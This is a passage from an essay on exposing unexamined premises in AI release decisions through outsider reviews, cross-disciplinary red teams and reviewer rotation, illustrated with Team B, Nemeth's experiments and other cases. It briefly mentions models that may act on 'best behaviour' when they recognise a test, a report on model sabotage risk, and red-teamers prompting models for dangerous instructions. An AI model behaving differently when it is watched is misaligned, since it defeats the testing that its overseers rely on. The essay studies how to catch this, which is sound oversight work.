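- What would your field want proved here before anyone acted?
- When has your field drawn a similar conclusion and been wrong?
- What would you expect people to be measuring that nobody in this plan measures?
- Which terms in the brief would your colleagues refuse to accept without a definition?

The first question can lead to a premise through ordinary technical reasoning. Suppose the model showed no serious misbehaviour in 3,000 test conversations. If it misbehaves in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no case in 3,000 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1 in 1,000. The tests therefore cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1 in 1,000, at which a model that holds a million conversations a day would misbehave almost a thousand times daily. Drug safety specialists know this arithmetic well, because a trial of 3,000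 patients can miss a rare side effect for the same reason. A reviewer from that field would point out that the calculation assumes the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, and would ask why anyone thinks they are. An alignment researcher could do the same calculation but might never ask about that assumption.

The question about past mistakes draws on what outsiders already know. Of the InnoCentive winners whom Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed, 72.5% had based their entry at least partly on a solution that they or somebody else had already developed. Losing entrants gave similar answers, so reusing old work did not make people more likely to win. Still, much of what outsiders contribute seems to be methods or results already familiar in their own fields. Entrants who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win, which is a weak reason to prefer a specialist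 in another field to a well-read generalist.

When asked about their own field, outsiders will give answers related to it, but they may also have noticed something unrelated. The organiser should leave time at the end to ask whether anything else seemed odd.

### Recording naive questions

Jeppesen and Lakhani, borrowing a phrase from the sociologists Gieryn and Hirsh, say outsiders can offer "a useful ignorance of prevailing assumptions and theories". This ignorance shows up in questions that sound naive, which a team member taking notes will tend to translate into the field's language. For example, the outsider asks, "How do you know it isn't just on its best behaviour?" and the team member writes "asked about evaluation awareness", the field's term for a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. The question then looks like a topic that colleagues are already studying, so nobody feels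 any need to answer it for this plan.

Someone who does not belong to the team should therefore keep the log and write down each question word for word before anyone replies. They then add the team's answer and what supports it. A log for the release plan might begin like this invented one:

| The outsider's question | The team's answer | What supports the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you ask each question only once? | No, twenty times. The brief left that out. | A fact the team can show |
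| Could it have seen the questions before? | We searched the training data and removed the matches. | A check that somebody carried out |
| Who decided what counts as unwanted? | It is the standard list. | Custom |
| Who keeps watching after release? | The tests would have caught anything serious. | The premise in question |

The last two entries are candidates for shared premises. Nobody on the team had evidence for these answers, which probably seemed too obvious to need any. A quick, confident answer without evidence is a better sign of a shared premise than a long argument, because people who argue at length have usually heard the objection before.

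Keeping such a log is slow, and most entries will turn out to be simple misunderstandings. The team should still keep them all, because it would have to rely on its own sense of what is silly to decide which ones to remove.

### When to stop

A fixed time limit is safer than stopping when the outsider runs out of questions, because an outsider who has absorbed the team's premises will also run out. One workable limit is a day for the cold reading and the explanation, a second day for the four questions, and a few weeks in which the outsider can send in afterthoughts. InnoCentive's winning solutions arrived an average of 84 days after the company posted the problem, so good ideas do not always come in a meeting. The drawback is that the team will sometimes stop an outsider who was about to find something.

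If the team can afford a second outsider, it can give them either the original brief or one revised to answer the first outsider's questions. The revised brief saves time. The original leads to repeated questions, but it reveals to the organiser, who should take them especially seriously, which questions people from two different fields ask independently. Answering the repeated questions will probably cost less than hiring the second outsider, so the original brief is the better choice.

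### How distance from the field related to winning

Jeppesen and Lakhani call InnoCentive's approach broadcast search, because a company announces its problem to everyone instead of choosing whom to ask. They analysed 166 problems that 26 companies had posted to a network that grew to about 80,000 scientists. The companies awarded prizes for 49 of them, or 29.5%. That is a good result, because the companies' own laboratories had failed to solve most of the problems, in some cases for several years.

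To find out who won, they surveyed the people who submitted solutions and got 320 complete replies, 39 of them from winners. Each person rated how far the problem was from their own field on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after adjusting for the hours people put in and for who chose to enter.

The estimate is shaky. Its standard error is about half as large as the effect, and the p-value rose to 0.11 when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out team entries. People also rated their own distance, and winners may have enjoyed describing themselves as outsiders. Jeppesen and Lakhani found no sign of a curve, which might have appeared if people at a middle distance did best, but with only 39 winners they could easily have missed one.

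They found a larger effect for gender, which they used as a stand-in for distance from the scientific establishment. Women who entered were 23.4% more likely to win than men, although only seven of the winners in the survey were women.

An organiser cannot expect the same benefit from inviting one person from a distant field, because the solvers selected themselves. On average, about 241 people read a problem's full statement and about 10 sent in a solution. Most people whose knowledge didn't help were presumably among the 231 who sent nothing, whereas an invited outsider hasn't been filtered in this way. A team could get similar self-selection by publishing its brief and paying for good objections, if it is willing to make the plan public and read many poor replies.

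The bigger difference is how people judge the results. A company that asks for an enzyme stabiliser can test whether it works. Jeppesen and Lakhani say that markets of this kind need clear criteria for a solution. The search for shared premises has none. When an outsider objects to the release plan, the team decides whether the objection is sound, and may use the disputed premise to do so. The log exists partly to let other people see what the team relied on when it dismissed a question.

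### What keeps outsiders away

Outsiders rarely enter a field uninvited, and evidence from biomedical research suggests that the presence of a leading scientist may be one reason. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar specialities whose leading scientist was still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while the number by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. Most of the increase came from people who had published little or nothing in the speciality before. The increase was largest, at about 38%, for papers in the top 1% by citations.

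The stars do not seem to have deliberately excluded outsiders. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on panels that award US National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. In support, they found that papers by non-collaborators rose by about 18% after the death of a star with above-average NIH funding, but by only about 1% after the death of one with less.

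The type of speciality may also matter. Newcomers' papers increased by about 22% where existing papers were spread over a range of topics and by about 7% where they were tightly clustered, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the pattern is real, specialities whose members agree most about questions and methods are the least likely to attract newcomers.

The newcomers drew on different literature. Papers that cited nothing from the speciality increased by about 14%, while papers that cited some of its work did not increase. But Azoulay and colleagues warn that the newcomers did not necessarily overturn the speciality's assumptions, and an indirect measure suggested that their work caused no radical disruption. They applied newer ideas to its mainstream topics. Attracting outsiders to a field therefore does not guarantee that they will question its premises, so somebody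 has to ask them to.

The study covers only the life sciences, and Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying it to fields organised differently. Still, it suggests an easy precaution, which is to keep the best-known person on the team out of the early meetings and have a junior member give the explanations. InnoCentive goes further by keeping the company and the solver anonymous to each other until the company has picked a winner. An outsider who does speak up may also struggle to be heard, a difficulty described in research reviewed in *Adapting to LLMs* (2025).

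### Bringing other fields into alignment research

Several programmes have tried to widen alignment research by recruiting people to become alignment researchers. An outsider review only asks someone to examine a plan, without joining the field. These programmes still show how hard it is to find outsiders and to keep their thinking different from the field's.

Refine, which ran from August to October 2022, had the most ambitious aim: Shimi wanted participants to develop research agendas radically different from the existing ones. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he scored the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing ideas of their own that were not radically different, one was still working on an idea, one had turned to building up the field, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. He also credited the program with about 25 posts by participants,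 and said several alignment researchers had told him that the group had come to understand the problem deeply.

He blamed the recruiting first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that much of the field already came from, so he drew similar people. He wrote that there was no way he would have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist. Two of the five participants had already been closely involved in alignment research, two had thought about it a good deal on their own, and only one was fairly new to it. The five came from continental Europe and Southeast Asia, which shows that a group's mix of nationalities can hide how similar its members' outlooks are.

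We can therefore learn little from Refine about what outsiders can do, because it had hardly any. Shimi also thought he should have given participants an earlier and fuller tour of the field, but he was training them to produce research that others in alignment could use, which takes a thorough knowledge of the problem. The advice to explain little still holds for a reviewer, who only has to ask why the team believes something and needs to know much less. He had also arranged for five established alignment researchers to evaluate the work. They could judge whether an idea was useful by the field's standards, but they were poorly placed to recognise an objection to those standards.

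PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) has come closer to recruiting real outsiders, through fellowships for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature and society. Its first fellowship, in 2022, took twenty people from fields including neuroscience, philosophy, physics and biology. Only three came from economics or computational social science, and Shimi remarked that even PIBBSS had trouble recruiting from the fields most different from alignment. The fellows also spent six weeks in a reading group on the risks of AI before they started work, so they may have absorbed some of the field's assumptions by then.

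In its account of the 2023 programme, PIBBSS describes the fellowship as "centrally a talent intervention", meaning that its main purpose is to bring people into the field. By that standard it has done well. PIBBSS reports that the 2024 fellowship helped several researchers move into AI safety, and that a mentor called one result "a 70th percentile paper" in interpretability research. That praise compares a newcomer's work with other papers in an established speciality, and is not evidence that the newcomer questioned the speciality itself. PIBBSS also said that it wanted a better balance of research directions in future, so its organisers may have noticed that fellows were drifting into established specialities.

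The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project recruits researchers by offering grants for alignment research. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, cite it as a scheme aimed mainly at technical work. They argue that the wording of such schemes signals which methods the funder values and discourages researchers who study people from writing a proposal. They did not count applications or talk to people whom the wording had put off, so this is a plausible guess. In any case, grant holders are funded to do alignment research, not to criticise the premises of the call for proposals.

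Bo and colleagues have better evidence on what else keeps out studies that collect data directly from people, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Survey respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Obstacle | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
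| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study, while another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Junior researchers described supervisors who opposed working with human subjects. One pursued their own interests while making their doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Technical researchers worked with other disciplines less often than the other respondents did. Most respondents came through one conference or the research team's contacts. People who dislike such studies probably did not volunteer, so resistance may be stronger than the results suggest.

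The interviews come closer than any of the recruitment programmes to revealing a shared premise. One technical researcher said that the hard part is defining a bad output, and added that "my work was assuming you have this defined". The release plan depends on the same assumption, because it relies on a standard list of unwanted behaviours. Bo and colleagues also recall explainable AI, the attempt to make models give reasons for their answers. Researchers built their methods on the premise that people make better decisions when they can see why a model answered as it did. Experiments later showed that explanations can make people rely too much on the model and make worse decisions. The researchers could have improved the explanations for years without discovering this if they had not watched people use them.

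### Reviewers from inside the field

Independent reviewers need far less explanation, and AI developers have begun to use them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, reviews the risk reports that developers write about their own models. In 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but questioned some of the report's reasoning and evidence.

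Few outsiders have the experience to judge how much a particular test of a model can show. METR's staff do, because they design such tests. But a disagreement about how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion is a finding about one company's argument, and their experience also puts them in a poor position to notice what everyone who designs these tests takes for granted.

Embedded evaluators are third-party reviewers who work inside a company. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These promises are too recent to judge by their results. If the companies keep them, the evaluators should see much more than a visitor could, but they will also work every day alongside the people whose assumptions they are supposed to question. A company that wants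 to find its shared premises could give one of these positions to someone trained in another field and record their questions from the first day.

### What the outsider needs

To judge the release plan, an outsider needs to see the test questions, a sample of the model's answers and any reports of trouble with earlier models, as well as the brief. Secrecy is an obstacle, but companies on InnoCentive handle it by sharing information in stages. Anyone on the network can read a short summary, and those who want the details first sign an agreement that covers confidentiality. A team can do the same, as long as the agreement lets the outsider keep a copy of their own questions.

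Outsiders also need to be paid. InnoCentive's prizes averaged $29,689, but most entrants got nothing. If a team pays only for objections it accepts, the outsider will learn to raise the ones the team already likes. A flat fee for the agreed days avoids this. The review is cheap compared with programmes that turn outsiders into researchers. According to Longterm Wiki's *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*, the funder Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totalling $1,686,290 for a single summer fellowship.

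Outsiders need more time to learn a field than it seems. People who entered InnoCentive's contests spent an average of 42.7 hours on a solution, and the winners spent about 112. Finding a premise may take less work than solving a chemistry problem, but an outsider who visits for an afternoon will form little more than first impressions. If the outsider has a job elsewhere, the organiser may have to ask the employer to release them for several days.

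Finally, one named person who can change or delay the release has to answer the questions still open in the log, because anyone else can only pass them on. For each question, this person gives evidence, changes the plan, or signs a statement that the team is relying on the premise without evidence. The outsider sees the answers and can reply once before the decision. The team may have to postpone the release, so the organiser should get this person's agreement before the outsider starts reading.

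## Running a cross-disciplinary red team

Members of a red team must build the strongest case they can against the release plan, whatever they think of it themselves. An outside reviewer may instead ask questions, get good answers and conclude that the plan is sound. Because the reviewer was free to object, that approval is some evidence that the plan is good. A red team will object to any plan, so the existence of its objections is no evidence against this one, and an organiser should consider only their content.

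Requiring red-team members to attack helps them find shared premises. A reviewer stops asking questions once the answers seem satisfactory, and answers that rest on a shared premise satisfy nearly everyone. A red-team member who has to explain how the model could do harm after passing every test cannot stop there. If she accepts the test results, she has to deny something the team takes for granted. The drawback is a one-sided report that mixes good objections with poor ones.

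AI companies use the term "red team" more narrowly. Their red-teamers usually attack the model, for example by writing prompts meant to draw dangerous instructions out of it. The results become part of the evidence for releasing the model, and they rest on the same premise as the other tests. An organiser here needs a red team that attacks the plan, including that premise. The team is cross-disciplinary if its members trained in several fields, so that they do not all share one field's premises.

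### Assigned critics and sincere ones

The best-known assigned critic is the devil's advocate, an office the Catholic Church created in 1587. The devil's advocate had to argue against candidates for sainthood, for example by claiming that their miracles were fraudulent. Managers later adopted the idea by having one member of a group argue against the favoured option. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, the critic must also propose an alternative.

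In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, Charles Schwenk found that people who received a devil's advocate's critique made better decisions than people who received only an expert's recommendation. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was weaker. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods directly in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, giving 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced higher-quality assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. This is encouraging for someone looking for premises, but both methods assign the critic's role, so the experiment could not show whether a sincere critic would have done better.

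The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested that in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for a personal injury, choosing from eight amounts that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Nemeth knew from earlier trials that everyone would start with a low figure. She had written the messages that each participant received from the others. In some groups, one of these supposed members argued for high compensation as a personal opinion. In others, the supposed member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. In the remaining groups, nobody disagreed.

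Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for the view they already held.

The second experiment, published in 2001, tried to make the devil's advocate as much like a sincere dissenter as possible. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same prepared objections in every version. One devil's advocate kept her own view hidden, one was known to disagree with what she was arguing, and one was known to believe it. None of them made a significant difference to the number or quality of solutions people suggested afterwards. Only the dissenter who had not been assigned the role led people to suggest more solutions and more creative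 ones. Nemeth thinks people respond differently to a role because they cannot hope to change the mind of someone who is acting.

A German experiment found a similar result with participants who were closer to real reviewers. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports on 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Some groups agreed from the start, and others had a minority that sincerely favoured a different option. Half of the groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. The members' confidence explained part of the effect.

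These findings are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared an assigned critic with no critic, while Nemeth mainly compared an assigned critic with a sincere one. Nemeth gave every critic the same script, so her experiments measured how listeners reacted to an objection, not which objections a critic would think of. When looking for shared premises, the objections a critic would think of matter at least as much. An assigned critic who holds a premise won't attack it, however well she plays the part, whereas a sincere critic who rejects it will start there. The argument for sincere critics is therefore probably stronger than the experiments indicate, though this conclusion comes from reasoning, not data.

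Nemeth also told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a lone challenger frees other people to disagree even when the challenger is wrong. That would help a team whose members are hiding doubts, but if they have none, they need a critic who is right about something.

A sincere critic may not get a fair hearing either. The Catholic Church abolished the office of devil's advocate in 1983, and when it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited one of her fiercest critics, Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her. One of his complaints was that she wanted to convert people to Catholicism. The Church listened to him and decided that this argument was irrelevant. The judges could hardly have decided otherwise, because they believed conversion was good, which was the premise he was attacking. He had no one else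 to appeal to.

### Team B

In 1976 the US government let sincere critics challenge its official estimates of Soviet nuclear strategy. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, believed the estimates had been understating the growth of Soviet weapons, and in August 1975 it proposed a competing analysis. William Colby, then head of the CIA, deflected the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it the following year. Three outside groups then examined the same secret data as the government's own analysts. Two worked on technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied what the Soviet leaders wanted.

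The historian Richard Pipes led Team B, and its members and advisers included another professor, retired generals, diplomats and a RAND analyst. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members could use a library of documents, ask for more and arrange to talk to government staff.

Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) is one of the clearest cases of a red team exposing a shared premise. Its main charge was that US intelligence estimates relied on "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders would behave as American leaders would in the same position. Americans generally thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that Soviet leaders did too, and that they wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B called these "unspoken assumptions" and said that much of America's political, intellectual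 and business world shared them. It traced them to a commercial culture that regards peace as normal, a belief in social equality, and the long period in which no enemy could threaten American territory.

Team B found the premise by reading old estimates, some from the early 1960s, alongside the current ones and looking for mistakes that persisted when their writers changed. In 1964 the estimators saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles. By 1967–68 they accepted that it might want parity, and only in 1974–75 did they treat superiority as a serious possibility. They had also asserted, without giving any evidence, that Soviet leaders considered superiority out of reach. An alignment team can use the same method with little effort by reading its release documents for the last several models. If an assumption persists after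 the staff has changed completely, the whole field probably shares it.

*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a paper in the CIA's files, gives a practical reason why the analysts had neglected evidence about Soviet thinking. Readers kept demanding hard facts, and supplying them took up much of the analysts' time.

Team B had a premise of its own. According to its report, the organisers had "deliberately selected" members known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the official one. Its task was to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates allowed. It tended to read any evidence, and even a lack of evidence, as a sign of Soviet ambition. Soviet scientists had spent heavily on ways to detect American submarines without using sound, but nobody had found a working system. Team B thought this "difficult to understand"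 and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The Iraq analysts reasoned the same way a quarter of a century later, when they attributed the absence of weapons to concealment.

Team B also expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, put the actual figure at 235. Part of the dispute about the Backfire was whether the Soviets intended it to attack the United States, since its range without refuelling was short. Team B pointed out that the United States planned to use its own FB-111 against Soviet targets, even though the FB-111 had a shorter range. This argument used American practice to infer the purpose of a Soviet aircraft, which comes close to the habit Team B was criticising.

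Team B's analysis has not held up well. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and intelligence analyst, judged in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a chapter for the CIA, that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examines the related claim that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy American missiles in a first strike. It concludes that the outcome of such an attack would have been so uncertain that having this ability probably could not have produced political gains.

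The evidence on the central premise, though, is more mixed than Garthoff's verdict suggests. After the Cold War, the contractor BDM interviewed former Soviet officers, military analysts and industrial specialists. According to History News Network, the interviews indicate that the Soviet side recognised that nuclear war would be catastrophic and still supported preparations to fight one that nobody would survive. The estimators were right that Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, and Team B was right that they prepared to fight it but wrong to infer from the preparations that they expected to win.

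The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) examined how the exercise was run and deliberately took no position on whose estimates were correct. It considered outside criticism legitimate but concluded that the choice of members for the group on Soviet aims had predetermined the outcome. That group also spent much of its effort on earlier estimates, although it had been told to write alternatives to the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Details leaked to the press in a garbled, one-sided form.

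The two technical groups did better. They worked separately from the government's analysts and then met with them, and both sides changed their views on some points. The committee does not explain the difference, but one likely reason is that the two sides in a technical dispute usually accept the same kinds of evidence, whereas nobody could measure what the Soviet leaders wanted.

One member, Senator Gary Hart, was harsher. He called the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker, and thought it had stifled balanced views though it was meant to encourage dissent. The official side already included analysts from the armed services, who had the right to record their disagreement and often did.

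The committee recommended that future panels be broadly representative. That would have prevented the worst of Team B's bias, but a panel that represents every existing opinion still leaves out views that nobody holds yet, and it may settle on a compromise. Another option is to use two red teams that lean in opposite directions. A team that looks only for signs that a threat is underestimated will expose only premises that make the threat look smaller. In 1976 nobody commissioned a Team C to argue that the estimates were too alarming, so errors in that direction went unchallenged.

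### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Team B lasted twelve weeks, and its members complained that this was too short. Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a permanent red team after Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel in October 1973. Israeli analysts had been confident that Egypt would not start a war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Officers in this small unit write papers against the prevailing assessment and can send them directly to top leaders.

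In the years before the attack of 7 October 2023, the prevailing assessment was that Israel had deterred Hamas, the group that governed Gaza, and that Hamas did not want a major war. Israeli press reports after the attack said that the head of the unit had warned against relying on this assessment in the preceding weeks. In its own inquiries, which it began to publish in February 2025, the army blamed the long-held belief that Hamas was deterred. Intelligence officers had also obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack but judged it beyond the group's abilities. The unit's papers did not change how the army defended the border.

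If the press reports are accurate, the unit did what it was set up to do, but it made no difference. The unit could send papers to senior people, but they did not have to answer. Nemeth's experiments also suggest that readers may treat the unit's warnings as a routine exercise, even when the writer believes them, because everybody in the directorate knows that the unit's job is to disagree. One case cannot show how often this happens, and any successes the unit had would be much harder to see from outside than this failure.

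### The Red Team Challenge

Psychologists have tried the method on a much smaller target. In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, Tiokhin and Lakens (2020) explain that they and two colleagues, Nicholas Coles and Ruben Arslan, were dissatisfied that researchers usually find a paper's serious faults only after it has passed peer review and been published, even in prestigious journals. The four wondered whether paid critics could find the faults first.

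*Get your research project reviewed by the Red Team* (2020) describes a red team review of a study by Coles. Five people received $200 each to examine the data, code and manuscript, plus a further payment for each critical error. Arslan, the neutral arbiter, decided which errors counted. Coles chose him because he had been sceptical of the research plans at a conference. Arslan also hoped to recruit some of the critics from the readers of a statistics blog known for its critical comments.

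The critics raised 107 issues. Arslan reported that they included some major problems and some nitpicking. The stipends totaled $1,000, which is excellent value at less than $10 an issue, but a red team leaves somebody else to sort the major problems from the minor ones.

The exercise shows that paid critics can find many faults in a single study, but it is much weaker evidence that they can find a field's shared premises. Arslan's summary separates serious issues from trivial ones, but not mistakes specific to this study from assumptions that most psychologists make. The terms also steered the critics towards study-specific mistakes. An arbiter can confirm an error in the code, but he would have had trouble calling, say, psychologists' usual way of measuring emotion an error in this study, because the same objection would apply to hundreds of published papers. There was also no comparison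 group of ordinary reviewers, so nobody knows how many of the 107 issues a journal would have caught.

### Two camps on AI risk

A red team's report is useful only if its readers can change their minds. The best evidence on whether they do, on a question close to alignment, comes from an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, had held a tournament in the summer of 2022 that revealed large disagreements between specialists in the main threats to humanity and generalist forecasters about those threats.

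The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* summarises the follow-up, which ran in April and May 2023 and brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses this century. The "concerned" participants were specialists, while the sceptics were mainly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They discussed their reasons and looked together for cruxes, which are questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their long-term forecasts the most.

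| Group | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's forecast moved by five percentage points but still ended at more than 160 times the sceptics'. Resolving one of the best cruxes that the participants found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

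The full report, also from the Forecasting Research Institute, examines several explanations for the disagreement. The camps differed more in their long-term expectations than in their expectations for the years before 2030. They also judged arguments differently. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. Neither the differences over the years before 2030 nor poor engagement or a failure to understand the other side accounted for most of the disagreement.

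A red team should look for premises like the one behind that last difference. Suppose an argument has five steps, each 80% likely to hold given the ones before it. The conclusion then has a probability of about 33%, which is alarming if the conclusion is a catastrophe. A sceptic may accept all five estimates and still set the result aside, because people who reason this way about the future have often been wrong. Two months of debate about each step will not settle that disagreement, because it is about whether to multiply the probabilities at all. Researchers who already work on catastrophic risk seldom have to defend doing so to one another.

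The two camps were closer on a broader question, the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also describes this finding as surprising. A large part of the dispute was therefore about speed. An organiser who had asked only about this century could have concluded that the sceptics dismissed the danger.

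*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal article on the collaboration, presents it as a study of the method's limits. The collaboration is also limited as evidence, because it had only 22 participants and the organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, who may be harder to move than most. The participants made their forecasts in spring 2023, when AI models were far weaker than they are now. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the failure to converge does not show which camp was being stubborn. Still, people argued in good faith for two months and barely changed their minds, which is a warning to anyone who expects a red team to persuade its audience in an afternoon. A more realistic aim is to write the premise down in a form that both sides recognise.

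### Setting one up for the release plan

The cases suggest how to organise a red team for the alignment team's release plan, although nobody has tested this procedure as a whole.

1. Mandate. The person who can stop the release writes and signs one page. It might read: "Suppose that six months after release the model has done serious harm, although it passed every test. Explain how." A second, smaller group gets the opposite page: "Suppose that the model was safe all along and our tests delayed it for no good reason. Explain how." The second group may find out that the tests count harmless behaviour as dangerous, which the first would never look for.

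2. Mix of disciplines. Four people are enough for the main group. It could include a specialist in drug safety, a designer of psychological tests, an investigator of industrial accidents, and an alignment researcher who has publicly disagreed with the company's approach. The alignment researcher is there to catch technical mistakes before they discredit the report. Each candidate first writes half a page on what worries them about such releases. The organiser picks people who already have a doubt, and makes sure that they don't all have the same one. Someone outside the team should make the choice, and should not know in advance what conclusion the company wants.

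3. Access to the raw material. The red team needs the transcripts of the tests, including runs that the team discarded, and the release documents for earlier models. It should be able to ask for anything else and to question staff. The organiser records every request that the company refuses, because a refusal may protect a premise as well as a secret.

4. Separate work before joint work. Each member works alone for the first week and writes down objections before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise the group will talk mostly about what all its members noticed, as groups in the hidden-profile experiments did. In the second week they exchange notes and help each other to sharpen the objections. They meet the alignment team only after that, and the team sends people senior enough to argue back.

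5. Written findings. Every finding names the premise it attacks and the step of the plan that depends on it. Each writer also states whether they believe the objection or are only making the best case. This is an attempt to keep the benefit of sincere dissent in a group that has orders to dissent. Nemeth's results give some reason to doubt that it will work, since her devil's advocate gained nothing from being known to believe her arguments.

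6. A reply from the team. The team answers each finding in writing by an agreed date, and the red team can respond once. An arbiter who belongs to neither side then decides whether each reply addresses the finding. The arbiter should come from a field that does not hold the premise, or the objection may meet the same fate as Hitchens's.

An invented finding from the drug safety specialist could look like this:

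| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Premise attacked | Passing in short conversations means passing in long ones |
| Where the plan depends on it | The step from the test results to the decision to release |
| How it could be false | The test conversations last a few minutes, and some users will talk to the model for hours |
| What follows if it is false | The pass rate describes only part of the model's real use |
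| What would count against the finding | Equally good behaviour late in long conversations |
| Does the writer believe it? | Yes, because trials of short treatments have missed harms from long-term use |

Three weeks for the main group, including the meeting and the replies, would be less time than Team B had, but the plan is a much smaller subject than Soviet strategy. The fee should be flat, as with a single outsider. The Red Team Challenge paid for each finding, which works when an arbiter can confirm errors. Here, it would reward small, certain objections over large, uncertain ones.

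### Signs of a ceremonial red team

Some companies run a red team so that they can say they had one. This is often clear from the schedule. If the company has already announced the release date when the red team starts, the findings can change the wording of the documents but can hardly affect the decision to release.

It is also a warning sign if the head of the project chose the critics, or if the same people criticise every plan and no longer surprise anyone. If the red team's mandate puts part of the plan off limits, the team can't question the premises in that part.

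The list of findings is worth checking for how much it requires the research team to change. If the team accepted every finding and fixed each in an afternoon, the red team was probably only editing the plan. If the team rejected every finding, an arbiter should look at the reasons. Team B's experience is a warning about the opposite problem. When every piece of evidence in a report points the same way, the critics may have reached their conclusion before they started.

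Finally, the organiser can check how the team replied to the finding about long conversations. "The model passed all our tests" does not address a doubt about what those tests can show. If the arbiter accepted that reply, the company is still relying on the premise that the red team exposed.

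## Rotating reviewers

Rotation means replacing reviewers on a schedule, before they stop questioning what the field takes for granted. The drug safety specialist who asked about long conversations could be useful again when the alignment team prepares its next release. By then she will know the field's vocabulary and have heard why people trust the tests. After four or five releases, she may find those reasons as convincing as the team does and stop asking about them.

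A group can replace an alignment researcher with one from another laboratory, which keeps the reviewer's field the same, or replace a drug safety specialist with an accident investigator, which changes it. It can also exchange members of the team itself with people from other teams. Almost all the evidence concerns replacing people with others from the same profession, and the best of it comes from company audits.

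### Company audits

An auditor checks a company's accounts before the company publishes them. A senior member of the audit firm, called a partner, leads the work. After several years the partner may be friendly with the company's managers and reluctant to question methods he approved the year before. A new partner has neither problem but knows less about the business. Audits should get worse during a partner's term if the harm from familiarity outweighs the benefit of knowing the client, and better if the benefit is larger.

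American regulators treat familiarity as the greater danger. The accountants' professional body introduced rotation in the 1970s, after Congress investigated the industry. A partner could lead the same audit for up to seven years and return after two. Congress tightened the rule in 2002, after Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed. Now both the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave after five years and stay away for five more. The European Union also requires companies to change audit firms, normally after ten years.

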